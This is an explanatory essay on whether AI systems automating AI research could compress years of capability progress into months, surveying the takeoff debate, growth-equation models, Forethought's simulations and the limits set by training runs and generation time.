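# Could AI-driven AI research produce a sudden jump in capabilities within months? The argument and the evidence

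## The claim and the steps of the argument

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress, with years of advances arriving in months or less, caused by AI systems helping to build better AI systems. The process in which each generation of systems helps to build the next is called recursive self-improvement. It already happens in a modest form. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them, and those companies want to automate the rest of their research too. The term recursive self-improvement applies at any speed, and most of the disagreement is about how fast the process will go.

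In the most ambitious forecast, AI systems come to do most AI research, and their work accelerates AI progress. Within about a year, AI systems have extremely superhuman general abilities, meaning that they far surpass the best human experts in most kinds of intellectual work, not just a few such as programming or mathematics. Someone can accept the beginning of this forecast and reject the end, because AI might do nearly all the research at a company while progress only doubles its pace. A sudden jump is a more modest event and is easier to test for. It means several years of AI progress, at the pace of 2024 and 2025, in under twelve months. Even a sudden jump might not bring extremely superhuman general abilities, since nobody knows how many years of ordinary progress they would take.

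A sudden jump within twelve months would have to come mostly from better software, meaning algorithms, data, code and training methods, on roughly the chips that companies already have. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who judge an explosion possible on present evidence, point out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually need years of manufacturing and construction.

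### Good's argument and the debate over takeoff

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people could have a machine design an even better machine. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Good's better-known version from 1965. In it, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

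Good's argument implies that machines will keep improving, but not by how much. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, that successor designs one 5 points better, and the gain keeps halving, the improvements continue forever, but their total never exceeds 20 points. Good also started from a machine that beats people at everything, whereas the argument examined here starts earlier, from systems that can do AI research.

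Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the term recursive self-improvement to a 2001 text by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ord uses it broadly, including for cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared recursion to reinvesting the returns on a bond, so that growth compounds instead of adding the same amount each year. Computers had improved exponentially while human brains of constant power did the research, so he thought it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers did the research. He expected progress either to peter out or to go "FOOM", accelerating too fast for people to follow. A pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader objected that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's equation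 can take any value, so no line separates fast from slow. This is a fair objection to the equation, but Yudkowsky's argument did not depend much on exact timing. In *What I Think If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that it would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson argued that a sudden jump was unlikely. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. The team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, and also demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community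 as well as a few big insights. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

Engelbart's tools did not do research themselves, so his case is weaker evidence about tools that do. Hanson expected growth to accelerate, but doubted that one machine or team would pull away from everybody else. He projected another transition, based on earlier ones such as those to farming and industry, that would take a few years at most and leave growth with a doubling time of a week to a month. He also expected computer emulations of human brains to arrive before hand-built AI, but machine learning has since moved much faster than brain emulation, as Scott Alexander observed in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

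Later writers kept the word "takeoff" for AI's passage from slight to overwhelming influence, but they defined its speeds differently. The research group AI Impacts records two sets of definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output normally takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

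Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman, according to Alexander's essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Alexander likened this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, yet the whole is far too steep to ski. A sudden jump in capabilities can likewise consist of many small steps, without any single discovery causing it.

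In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) recalls a scenario that was common a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Today's argument is about companies with thousands of researchers and vast data centres, whose systems already improve quickly. An acceleration there would start from a known pace, which makes the claim easier to check.

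### The basic quantities in one example

A hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 researchers, whose work over a year is its research labour. It uses some of its chips' time to test research ideas (experiment compute) and some for the long run that produces its next model (training compute). This year it buys enough chips to double its training compute, and its researchers find methods that reach the same performance with a quarter of the computing power, which is fourfold software progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through software, so it rises eightfold, or by three doublings, one from chips and two from software.

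Suppose AI assistants double the research labour that gets done, so that researcher uplift, the factor by which AI help multiplies this labour, is 2. If software progress kept pace, it would rise from two doublings a year to four. But some of the extra work repeats other work or has to wait for it, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. Suppose this leaves three doublings. The laboratory has no more compute for experiments than before, so there are twice as many ideas to test on the same chips, and software progress falls further, to 2.5 doublings. Chip purchases still add one doubling, so the total is 3.5 doublings a year instead of 3. The progress speed-up, the factor by which overall progress quickens, is therefore about 1.17. In later years the extra labour will add even less, because researchers pursue the easier ideas first.

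The size of this loss is uncertain. The standard growth model that Ord describes raises labour to a power of at most 1, so doubling labour at best doubles the pace of software progress. Chan and colleagues average estimates for three subfields of AI research and get a power of 1.40. At that value, doubling labour would multiply the pace of software progress by 2.6, and the imaginary laboratory would slightly more than double its overall progress. But their calculation leaves out limits on experiment compute. Their data also come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the gains they attribute to researchers may have come from that growth.

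Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and other measures track what the model can do. One is a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. Examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Anthropic's internal version (AECI). If scores begin to climb faster from one release date to the next, that is a sign of accelerating progress.

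A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. According to Chan and colleagues, the time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR doubled roughly every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continued, tasks that take a skilled human several months would be within reach by mid-2028.

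### Six premises

The case for extremely superhuman general abilities within a year rests on six premises.

1. AI systems can do nearly all AI research. Chan and colleagues expect this field to be among the first that AI automates, because the work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. "Nearly" deserves attention. If AI reduces nine tenths of a project to no time at all and people still need as long as before for the remaining tenth, the project runs ten times faster, and no improvement in the AI will make it run eleven times faster. The relevant evidence comes from tests of AI systems on research tasks, from trials with researchers who use them, and from company records of who does what.

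2. Automation creates a vastly larger and faster workforce. The evidence is mainly arithmetic about computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the one by the other gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day, and the margin of error that Chan and colleagues allow stretches from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, and it gives all the tokens to research and none to customers. It also treats many copies as equivalent to many experts, although, as Chan and colleagues concede, any number of mediocre researchers may fail to replace one genius.

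3. The workforce's output outruns diminishing returns. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers. AI research differs in that its product can join the workforce: a method that halves the cost of running an AI researcher doubles the number a company can run. The balance depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above 1, fully automated research speeds itself up. Historical data on research effort and efficiency supply estimates of r, and growth models show what would follow from them.

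4. Computing power, data and waiting time do not block the process. On computing power, the crux is whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion, according to Chan and colleagues, but nobody yet knows whether they must. On data, the supply of internet text is on course to fall behind even the current pace of progress after 2028. Models can partly make up for this in programming and mathematics by learning from their own checked attempts. Waiting time enters through the generation time, the time from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it in research. A main training run can take three months or more. If every round needed one, a year would hold at most four rounds, and a jump of four years would require a full year of ordinary progress from each.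 Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training. Records of training runs and of how companies divide their chips bear most directly on this premise.

5. There is enough room for improvement. Every such process must end somewhere, because physics limits what a given stock of chips can compute. Ord points out that a curve may rise explosively for a long stretch and still flatten later, perhaps many orders of magnitude above its starting point. Evidence is thinnest on this premise. Past efficiency gains show that there was room before, and they reveal little about how much is left.

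6. The gains extend to general abilities. An AI system can test a change to a training program in minutes and keep it if it works. In biology it may have to wait for a laboratory. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally. Ord adds a difficulty with the growth models. Many of them measure how cheaply an AI system runs, so what they describe is an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, and more copies of a system are not the same as a more intelligent system. Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. Scores on benchmarks outside AI research, and public records of discoveries in other fields, can show whether the gains spread.

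The first five premises together support a sudden jump in AI research ability. The sixth extends the jump to all other capabilities. Most of the premises can be partly true, in which case progress follows a different path.

### Four trajectories

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper classified the possibilities by comparing them to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out; if it is slightly above one, the reaction builds gradually; if it is far above one, the reaction explodes. He called the AI counterparts an intelligence "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion", and warned that the comparison was an illustration, not an argument. It is useful to distinguish four paths that AI progress could take after AI systems take over most AI research. The figures in the table are invented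 examples.

| Trajectory | Years of progress, at the 2024–2025 pace, in the first and second twelve months | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 5, then more or less depending on the room left | The workforce grows faster than research problems get harder, and nothing else holds it back |
| Lasting but constant speed-up | 2, then 2 | AI adds a great deal of labour, and later gains only keep up with the growing difficulty |
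| Continuation of the earlier trend | 1, then 1 | AI labour only makes up for ideas getting harder to find, or chips and human decisions set the pace |
| Acceleration that fades | 1.8, then 1.1 | AI labour uses up the easier improvements |

Continuation is not stagnation. Progress in 2024 and 2025 was fast, and another decade of it would change AI a great deal.

The value of r helps decide among these paths but does not settle the matter alone. In the simplest models of fully automated research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a constant rate when r is exactly 1, and slows when r is below 1. Separately, if millions of capable AI researchers began work in the same month, with enough chips for their experiments, they might make several years of progress before diminishing returns slowed them down. That would count as a sudden jump even with r below 1, as would a constant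 fivefold speed-up, because the definition depends on how much progress occurs in twelve months, not on the shape of the curve. For the first few months, a sudden jump, a constant speed-up and an acceleration that later fades could all look the same.

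## Growth models of the feedback loop

### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of the feedback loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. For AI research it reads:

dA/dt = δ · L^a · A^(1−b)

A is software efficiency, so a doubling of A means that the same performance takes half the computing power, and dA/dt is the speed at which A grows. L is research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponent a captures duplicated effort (the stepping-on-toes effect). At a = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At a = 0.5 they are only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent b captures ideas getting harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

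growth rate = δ · L^a / A^b

If the workforce stays the same size, the denominator keeps growing and progress slows. At b = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. Growth stays steady only if the workforce grows too, and efficiency then doubles a/b times each time the workforce doubles. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. Researchers can therefore estimate r by comparing how fast a field's workforce grew with how fast its results improved.

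In human research, the workforce grows only when somebody hires. Once AI systems do all the research, it also grows whenever they become cheaper to run. If a company devotes a fixed amount of computing power, C, to running AI researchers, their labour is L = C · A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^a · A^(1+a−b)

growth rate = δ · C^a · A^(a−b)

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^a, because there are twice as many AI researchers, and divides it by 2^b, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If a is greater than b (r is above 1), progress accelerates even if the company adds no chips. If a equals b, the growth rate stays constant, and if a is smaller, progress gradually slows.

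Ord derives the same equation but uses r for the exponent 1 + a − b instead of for a/b. Both versions of r equal 1 when a = b, but they can differ otherwise. For example, if a = 0.3 and b = 0.25, a/b is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.05. All values of r below are a/b.

### How long the acceleration takes

Progress can accelerate and still take decades to reach an unusual speed. If k = a − b and g is the growth rate on the day AI takes over all the research, the growth rate after t years is g/(1 − k·g·t). It reaches ten times its initial value after 0.9/(k·g) years, by which time efficiency has grown by a factor of 10^(1/k).

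Suppose that efficiency triples every year at first, so that g is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). If k is 0.5, the pace rises tenfold in about 1.6 years, by which time software is 100 times as efficient as at the start. If k is 0.1, the same acceleration takes about 8 years and requires a 10-billion-fold gain in efficiency. Software may not have that much room for improvement, in which case the pace would never rise tenfold.

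Both examples assume that research starts at its ordinary pace, but replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers would probably speed it up at once, before any feedback. If research starts out five times faster, g is five times as large and both times are divided by five, to about four months and 20 months. The table shows how many years of ordinary software progress the equation produces in the first twelve months after full automation.

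| k = a − b | Research starts at its ordinary pace | Research starts at five times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | No limit (the curve turns vertical in the fifth month) |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The vertical curve means that the equation stops describing reality some time before the fifth month. The left-hand column shows that r above 1 is not enough for a jump within a year, since even at k = 0.5 the first year brings only a year and a half of progress. In the right-hand column, at k = −0.1, a company gets four years of software progress in one year, although r is below 1 and its research slows throughout. Over a period this short, the initial speed-up can matter more than r.

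Chan and colleagues work through a case using their average estimates, a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. At today's pace, training efficiency doubles in about 4.5 months, and in their case each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months the pace is ten times today's, so what would now take a year takes about five weeks. The first twelve months bring only about 1.4 years of progress at today's pace, so a jump would not come until the second year.

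These times depend on the difference between a and b, so they can't be calculated from r alone, which is the ratio of a to b. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, a tenfold acceleration from an ordinary start takes about four years. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.25, it takes 16 years, although r is 1.2 in both cases. The formula also assumes that improvement is continuous and that every gain enlarges the workforce immediately. But real AI systems arrive in steps, and Ord shows that the generation time then limits how steep the curve can become.

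### Tasks that people still have to do

The equation L = C · A holds only if AI does all the work. If AI does a share f of a project and people do the rest at their old speed, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − f). This limit is tenfold at f = 90%, as mentioned earlier, and 1.33-fold at f = 25%, however fast or intelligent the AI becomes. If the AI needs a tenth of the human time for its share instead of none, the speed-up at 90% falls from tenfold to 5.3-fold.

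The calculation assumes that a project needs every task in fixed proportions. In practice a laboratory can shift some of its effort toward the tasks that AI has made faster. It might test fifty versions of a program instead of paying an expert to work out which is best. But AI may also create new work for people, such as checking its output, which would keep the real speed-up below the limit. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the one behind the growth equation, treats the strength of such bottlenecks, the share of tasks that AI performs, and its productivity at them as main determinants of how much AI can accelerate a field.

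Many economic models instead use the Cobb–Douglas assumption that plenty of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. If AI multiplies the output of a quarter of the tasks by 1,000, total output rises 5.6-fold (1,000 to the power of 0.25) rather than 1.33-fold, and it keeps rising as the AI improves. This assumption makes a model much more likely to predict explosive growth.

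Even under fixed proportions, the limit on the speed-up rises steeply as automation nears completion. Increasing the automated share of tasks from 25% to 50% raises the limit from 1.33 to 2, while increasing it from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10 to 100. Small speed-ups during partial automation are therefore weak evidence against a large one later. It remains unclear how quickly AI would master the last few tasks, which may well be last because they are the hardest for it.

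### A simulation of the period after full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a report by the research organisation of that name, puts probabilities on a jump. It considers a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that its research labour rises 900-fold. The company's stock of chips stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or to catch up with what the AI systems have done. The simulation then draws four quantities at random, many times over:

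- The initial speed-up of software progress ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall towards zero as software approaches its limits.
- The room for improvement ranges from 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.
- A sudden doubling of AI labour doubles the pace of software progress between 0.15 and 0.6 times, with a median of 0.3. (In the growth equation this is the exponent a.)

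Three or more years of AI progress fit into one year in about 60% of the simulations, and into four months in about 40%. Ten or more years fit into one year in about 20%. Forethought assumes that software and chips have each contributed half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress in one year means six years of software progress. Any growth in chips would add to this. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers.

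These results depend mainly on the first input, the initial speed-up. Six years of software progress in one year requires an average pace of six times normal, and Forethought's range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of exceeding six. Ten years of overall progress requires an average pace of twenty times normal, and the same range gives a 17% chance of exceeding twenty. Both figures almost match the final results. Feedback raises the total in some simulations and diminishing returns lower it in others, but neither changes the overall odds much. At the median values, the second doubling of software efficiency takes only about 3% less time than the first.

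The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would accelerate overall AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold and averaged 5-fold, which Forethought converts to 10-fold for software alone. Other researchers said in interviews that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which implies a 21-fold speed-up under some further assumptions. A calculation with the growth equation gives 15-fold, the product of a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers and a factor of 5.5 from their thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought chose a median below all three estimates, partly because earlier and weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements. The survey respondents had to imagine a workforce that has never existed, and the interviewees were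 considering less computing power rather than more researchers, so a median of 3 or 20 would also be hard to refute.

Forethought estimates how much more efficient AI training could become by comparing it with human learning. A person's learning up to adulthood takes roughly 10^24 computing operations, by one estimate, and Forethought supposes that the first system able to automate AI research takes 10^28. Matching human efficiency would therefore yield a 10,000-fold gain, give or take a factor of 100. Better teaching material and better learning algorithms than the brain's might multiply that gain by another 10^4 to 10^10. Forethought admits that much of this is guesswork. The research organisation Epoch AI found that training efficiency for GPT-2, an early language model, rose 100-fold in three years, and Forethought knows of no recorded gain much larger than that. Three years of overall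 progress correspond to a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, and if the chips stayed the same, software alone would have to supply it. That increase is well within the assumed limits, so the uncertainty about them matters mostly for the ten-year case.

The conclusions stay roughly the same in a variant with gradual automation, where AI speeds up research more and more before it takes over completely. Forethought did not model specific research methods, a radically new approach to AI, or the chance that the current approach stops working shortly after full automation, so it probably underestimates the chances of both very small and very large accelerations.

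### When software and chips improve each other

The models so far hold chips constant. If AI also does the research on chips, better software provides more AI researchers to design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers to improve software. In the simplest case, with all research in both fields automated, growth accelerates when the two fields' values of r add up to more than 1. For example, if r is 0.6 in each field, progress would slow down in either field alone but accelerate when the two are combined.

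*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a whole economy. Its model includes both the technological loop between fields of research and an economic loop, in which AI raises output and part of the extra output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by the same team, automating just 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough to make growth explosive, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating one task in chip research has about as much effect as automating ten in the production of final goods, because research on computer hardware has suffered much less from diminishing returns.

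These thresholds rest on the Cobb–Douglas assumption, under which a shortage of human work cannot hold up the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues accept that such shortages matter in reality. In a model that included them, each new batch of AI workers would add less than the last, and growth would trail off. They also show that growth can stay explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. How quickly it will do so is an empirical question that the model leaves open.

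In an economy only just above the threshold, growth could take many decades to become extreme. In one illustrative calculation, companies fully automate software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output in the model becomes infinite within six years. Growth in most of those years would be far less unusual than in the last one. The loop through chips also depends on factories and power supplies, so software matters much more for a jump within the first twelve months. Davidson and colleagues make a stronger case for an eventual acceleration in growth than for several years' worth of AI progress in the first year.

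### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating while the number of researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Unlike Forethought, they do not need to suppose that AI has taken over all the research, so they can apply their condition to the present. They divide the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

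1. *From research effort to efficiency.* This is a version of r in which people, AI labour and experiment compute all count as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because software efficiency, staff numbers and computing power have each been roughly tripling every year.
2. *From efficiency to capability.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by how scores have risen with training compute, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
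3. *From capability back to research effort.* This is the percentage by which one extra point on the index increases the research that gets done.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three values is above 1. Given the first two, each extra point must increase research effort by at least 15%.

Nobody has measured the third link properly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase. In the growth equation, doubling software efficiency now increases research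 effort by about half, whereas under full automation it would double AI labour.

The true figure for that period is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the survey was about their own work, which is only one part of research effort. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have added much more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing.

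The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, but they also list a newer estimate of a tenfold yearly gain for the whole process of developing a model. With that figure, the first link roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. So the calculation does not reliably show that the loop is still too weak. In a research note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two members of the team, call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

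The three sets of conditions differ mainly in what they allow to change.

| Model | Progress keeps accelerating if | Stage of automation | What can grow besides software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | r is above 1 | Complete | Nothing |
| Davidson and colleagues | The technological and economic loops outweigh diminishing returns | Any, and it can differ between sectors | Chips, investment and output |
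| Cunningham and colleagues | The product of the three links is above 1 | Any, including the present | Nothing in the main calculation |

If AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed and research needs only labour, all of these conditions reduce to r > 1. Real research also needs experiments, so a shortage of computing power could weaken the loop even after full automation. The size of this effect depends on how far extra labour can replace experiment compute, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate. Meeting any of these conditions does not by itself show that a sudden jump will follow, because an acceleration can sustain itself for years before it becomes fast.

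Cunningham and colleagues also describe ways the loop could start strongly and then weaken. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, total efficiency would at most double. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress would then come in a spurt and continue only if AI learned to improve the other parts of training too.

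Another possibility is that better algorithms are useful only with more chips. The usual assumption is that capability depends on effective compute, so a gain in efficiency is as good as a gain in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which efficiency gains stop helping once they outrun the available training compute. In that case, any number of AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful discoveries. Past improvements in AI have in fact tended to help large training runs more than small ones. But this may be because researchers expected to have ever more chips and looked for methods that suited them. AI researchers with a fixed stock might look for, and find, methods that don't need more chips.

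### Efficiency and intelligence

In all of these models, much depends on what A measures. If A is the efficiency of running an AI system, then L = C · A is simple arithmetic. But most estimates of r use training efficiency, and a gain there usually leads to a better system rather than more copies of the same one. Using training efficiency in the equation therefore requires a judgement about how many extra copies a better system is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour grows in direct proportion to training efficiency, and concede that this is questionable. Forethought treats a doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to two doublings in the number of copies, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. This judgement doubles its estimate of r, which is only slightly above 1 after several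 other adjustments.

Measuring intelligence directly would not solve the problem, because intelligence has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players. Over the same period, their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Progress that curves upwards on one scale of intelligence can be a straight line on another, so the shape of the curve alone cannot show whether an intelligence explosion is under way.

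Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty. In their condition, capability is only a step between software efficiency and research effort, so the choice of scale cancels out, and a company could check the condition without settling what intelligence is. But the condition then measures how much research gets done and how fast software improves, not what the resulting systems can do. In Forethought's model too, a thousand times as many AI researchers of the present kind can count as the same amount of progress as a smaller number of far more intelligent ones, if both speed up AI research equally.

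## How long one round of improvement takes

Before an improvement can speed up the next round of research, a company has to find it, build it into a new or modified system, test that system and start using it. Ord argues that most models neglect the time these steps take, called the generation time, even though it largely determines how steep an intelligence explosion can become.

### Acceleration without a vertical curve

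In the growth equation, any progress that keeps accelerating becomes infinite on a definite date. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that in 1960 three scientists fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve became infinite on 13 November 2026, which no real population could do.

Ord shows that lasting acceleration need not have this shape. One example is:

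dA/dt = A · log(A)

If dA/dt = A log(A), the growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes any exponential. But A never becomes infinite in a finite time, because it squares at regular intervals. If it takes a year to go from 10 to 100, it takes another year to reach 10,000 and another to reach 100 million. Under dA/dt = A², each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, so A becomes infinite by then.

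Growth of the first kind could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A. Few equations produce growth between an exponential and a vertical curve, and Ord concedes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push progress out of this range. But the range becomes much wider when the model includes the generation time.

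If every round takes three months, only four rounds fit into a year, and four finite gains add up to a finite total, however large they are. The total also stays finite if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. For A to become infinite by a given date, infinitely many rounds must fit before that date, so the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough that their lengths add up to a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on add up to an infinite time, whereas rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. If rounds shrink quickly enough, A becomes infinite even if each round adds the same amount.

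In each row of this table, the first round takes three months.

| Length of later rounds | Time for ten rounds | Rounds finished in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months each | 30 months | 4 |
| Each 20% shorter than the last | 13 months | 7 |
| Each half as long as the last, but at least a week | 7 months | 31 |
| Each half as long as the last, with no minimum | 6 months | No limit |

In the last row, the tenth round takes about four hours, which is hard to imagine if it involves training a large model. The third row is more relevant to a sudden jump. A minimum of one week per round rules out a vertical curve but still allows 31 rounds in the first year. Ord similarly points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, every year would bring a decade of progress.

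Two other models support the result about delays. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the feedback in the growth equation and find that any delay, however short, prevents A from becoming infinite. When r is above 1, A still grows faster than any exponential. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds that more chips and researchers make a small extra gain in research ability grow faster, but only up to a fixed multiple per development cycle. If the multiple is 2 and a cycle takes three months, the gain can grow at most 16-fold in a year.

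Ord considers it plausible that rounds will shorten as AI takes over the work, until they reach a minimum length. Progress would accelerate while the rounds were shortening, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off as it approached a ceiling.

### Training runs

Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much time-consuming steps would hold back automated research. The most important of these steps seems to be the main training run, which takes three months or more. Epoch AI finds that training time for companies' leading models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, at about nine months, because longer runs would not make economic sense.

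A training run that must finish by a certain date has a best length, because starting earlier allows more computation but locks in older methods. If the run takes d years and efficiency grows at a rate g, its result is proportional to d · e^(−g·d), which is highest when d = 1/g. If efficiency triples every year, the best length is about 11 months. If software progress became ten times faster, the best length would fall to about five weeks. Faster progress therefore gives companies a reason to shorten their runs.

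A shorter training run on the same chips does less computing, so a company has to use some of its efficiency gains to make up for this. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this slows the acceleration. If software efficiency must double five times before researchers find improvements twice as fast, the company needs a sixth doubling to halve the training time too. It uses that doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing, instead of a better model with the same amount. Each doubling of the pace then requires six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. But if one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the requirement to two, so it slows the most extreme scenarios the most.

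This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as AI takes over the research. In a second model, full automation arrives suddenly, when software efficiency is already doubling about every month and runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
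|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or other kinds of improvement are large. But a sudden jump requires far less than infinite efficiency. In the main example, with 100-day runs, effective training compute reaches 13 times its initial level after 200 days according to a table, which is slightly more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The accompanying text instead gives 100 times, or two years of progress. A version of Forethought's later simulation that includes retraining leads to broadly the same conclusion as the main version.

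### Improving a model without retraining it

Companies can also improve an existing model after its main training by training it further on particular skills, giving it tools, or improving its scaffolding, the software that organises its work. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed such methods and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. For most methods it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. The additional training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

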